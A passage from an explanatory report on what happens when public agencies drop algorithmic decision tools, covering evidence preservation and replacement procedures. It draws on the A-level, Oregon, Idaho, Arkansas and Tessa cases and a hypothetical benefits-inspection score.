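If the office also deleted the files, people harmed by the score would lose evidence they need. Idaho could restore earlier budgets only because it still knew what they were. The office should identify everyone the error affected before it deletes anything. It could then give a copy of the model and its records to an independent body for use in appeals, and forbid providers to train on them.

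### What takes the system's place

If the benefits office switched off the score, it would still have to choose whom to inspect, and whether the change helped would depend on how it chose. Organisations seldom go back to exactly what they did before.

| System | Before it | After the decision to drop or replace it |
|---|---|---|
| A-level algorithm | Exams | Teachers' proposed grades, or the algorithm's if higher |
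| Oregon's screening tool | Staff without this risk score | Staff with another standard procedure, Structured Decision Making |
| Idaho's budget tool | An older way of setting budgets | The same tool, with older budgets as an option |
| Tessa | A helpline with human staff | No chatbot, and the helpline staff had already lost their jobs |

Arkansas, too, replaced its home-care algorithm with another one. Agencies often have legal or practical reasons to want a standard procedure, even though campaigners against a system may imagine a return to human judgement. Many of the same questions about labels and thresholds then apply to the new procedure.

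Human judgement can bring back biases of its own. The A-level case allows an unusually direct comparison because the same students received grades from both their teachers and the algorithm. Teachers were more generous, and the algorithm treated state and private schools differently. But the exams that might have shown which grade was closer to what a student deserved never took place. If some teachers underestimated poorer students, switching to teachers' grades would have preserved that error.

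In child welfare, the best evidence concerns the use of algorithms rather than their removal. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* reviews research on the causal effects of the county's own tool and similar ones. Such studies can help an agency decide whether to adopt a score, but the agency can't assume that removing the score would reverse its effects. Staff who have used a score for years may have absorbed its errors, so they won't necessarily go back to deciding as they did before.

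Suppose the benefits office switches off the biased score that led it to inspect 1,200 lodgers a year instead of 1,000. Inspectors then choose the cases themselves and inspect 1,100. The remaining excess of 100 may come from a prejudice that the inspectors learned from the score, or from one they already had. Inspection records from before the score was introduced could help to distinguish the two, if lodgers haven't changed since. A stronger test would be to withdraw the score from different offices at staggered times, chosen at random.

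Owners tend to drop a system in the middle of a scandal, so they rarely have time to record the decisions made under it first. Tessa's owner, for example, took two days to drop it. An agency that is planning a replacement, as Idaho is, does have time to make that record.
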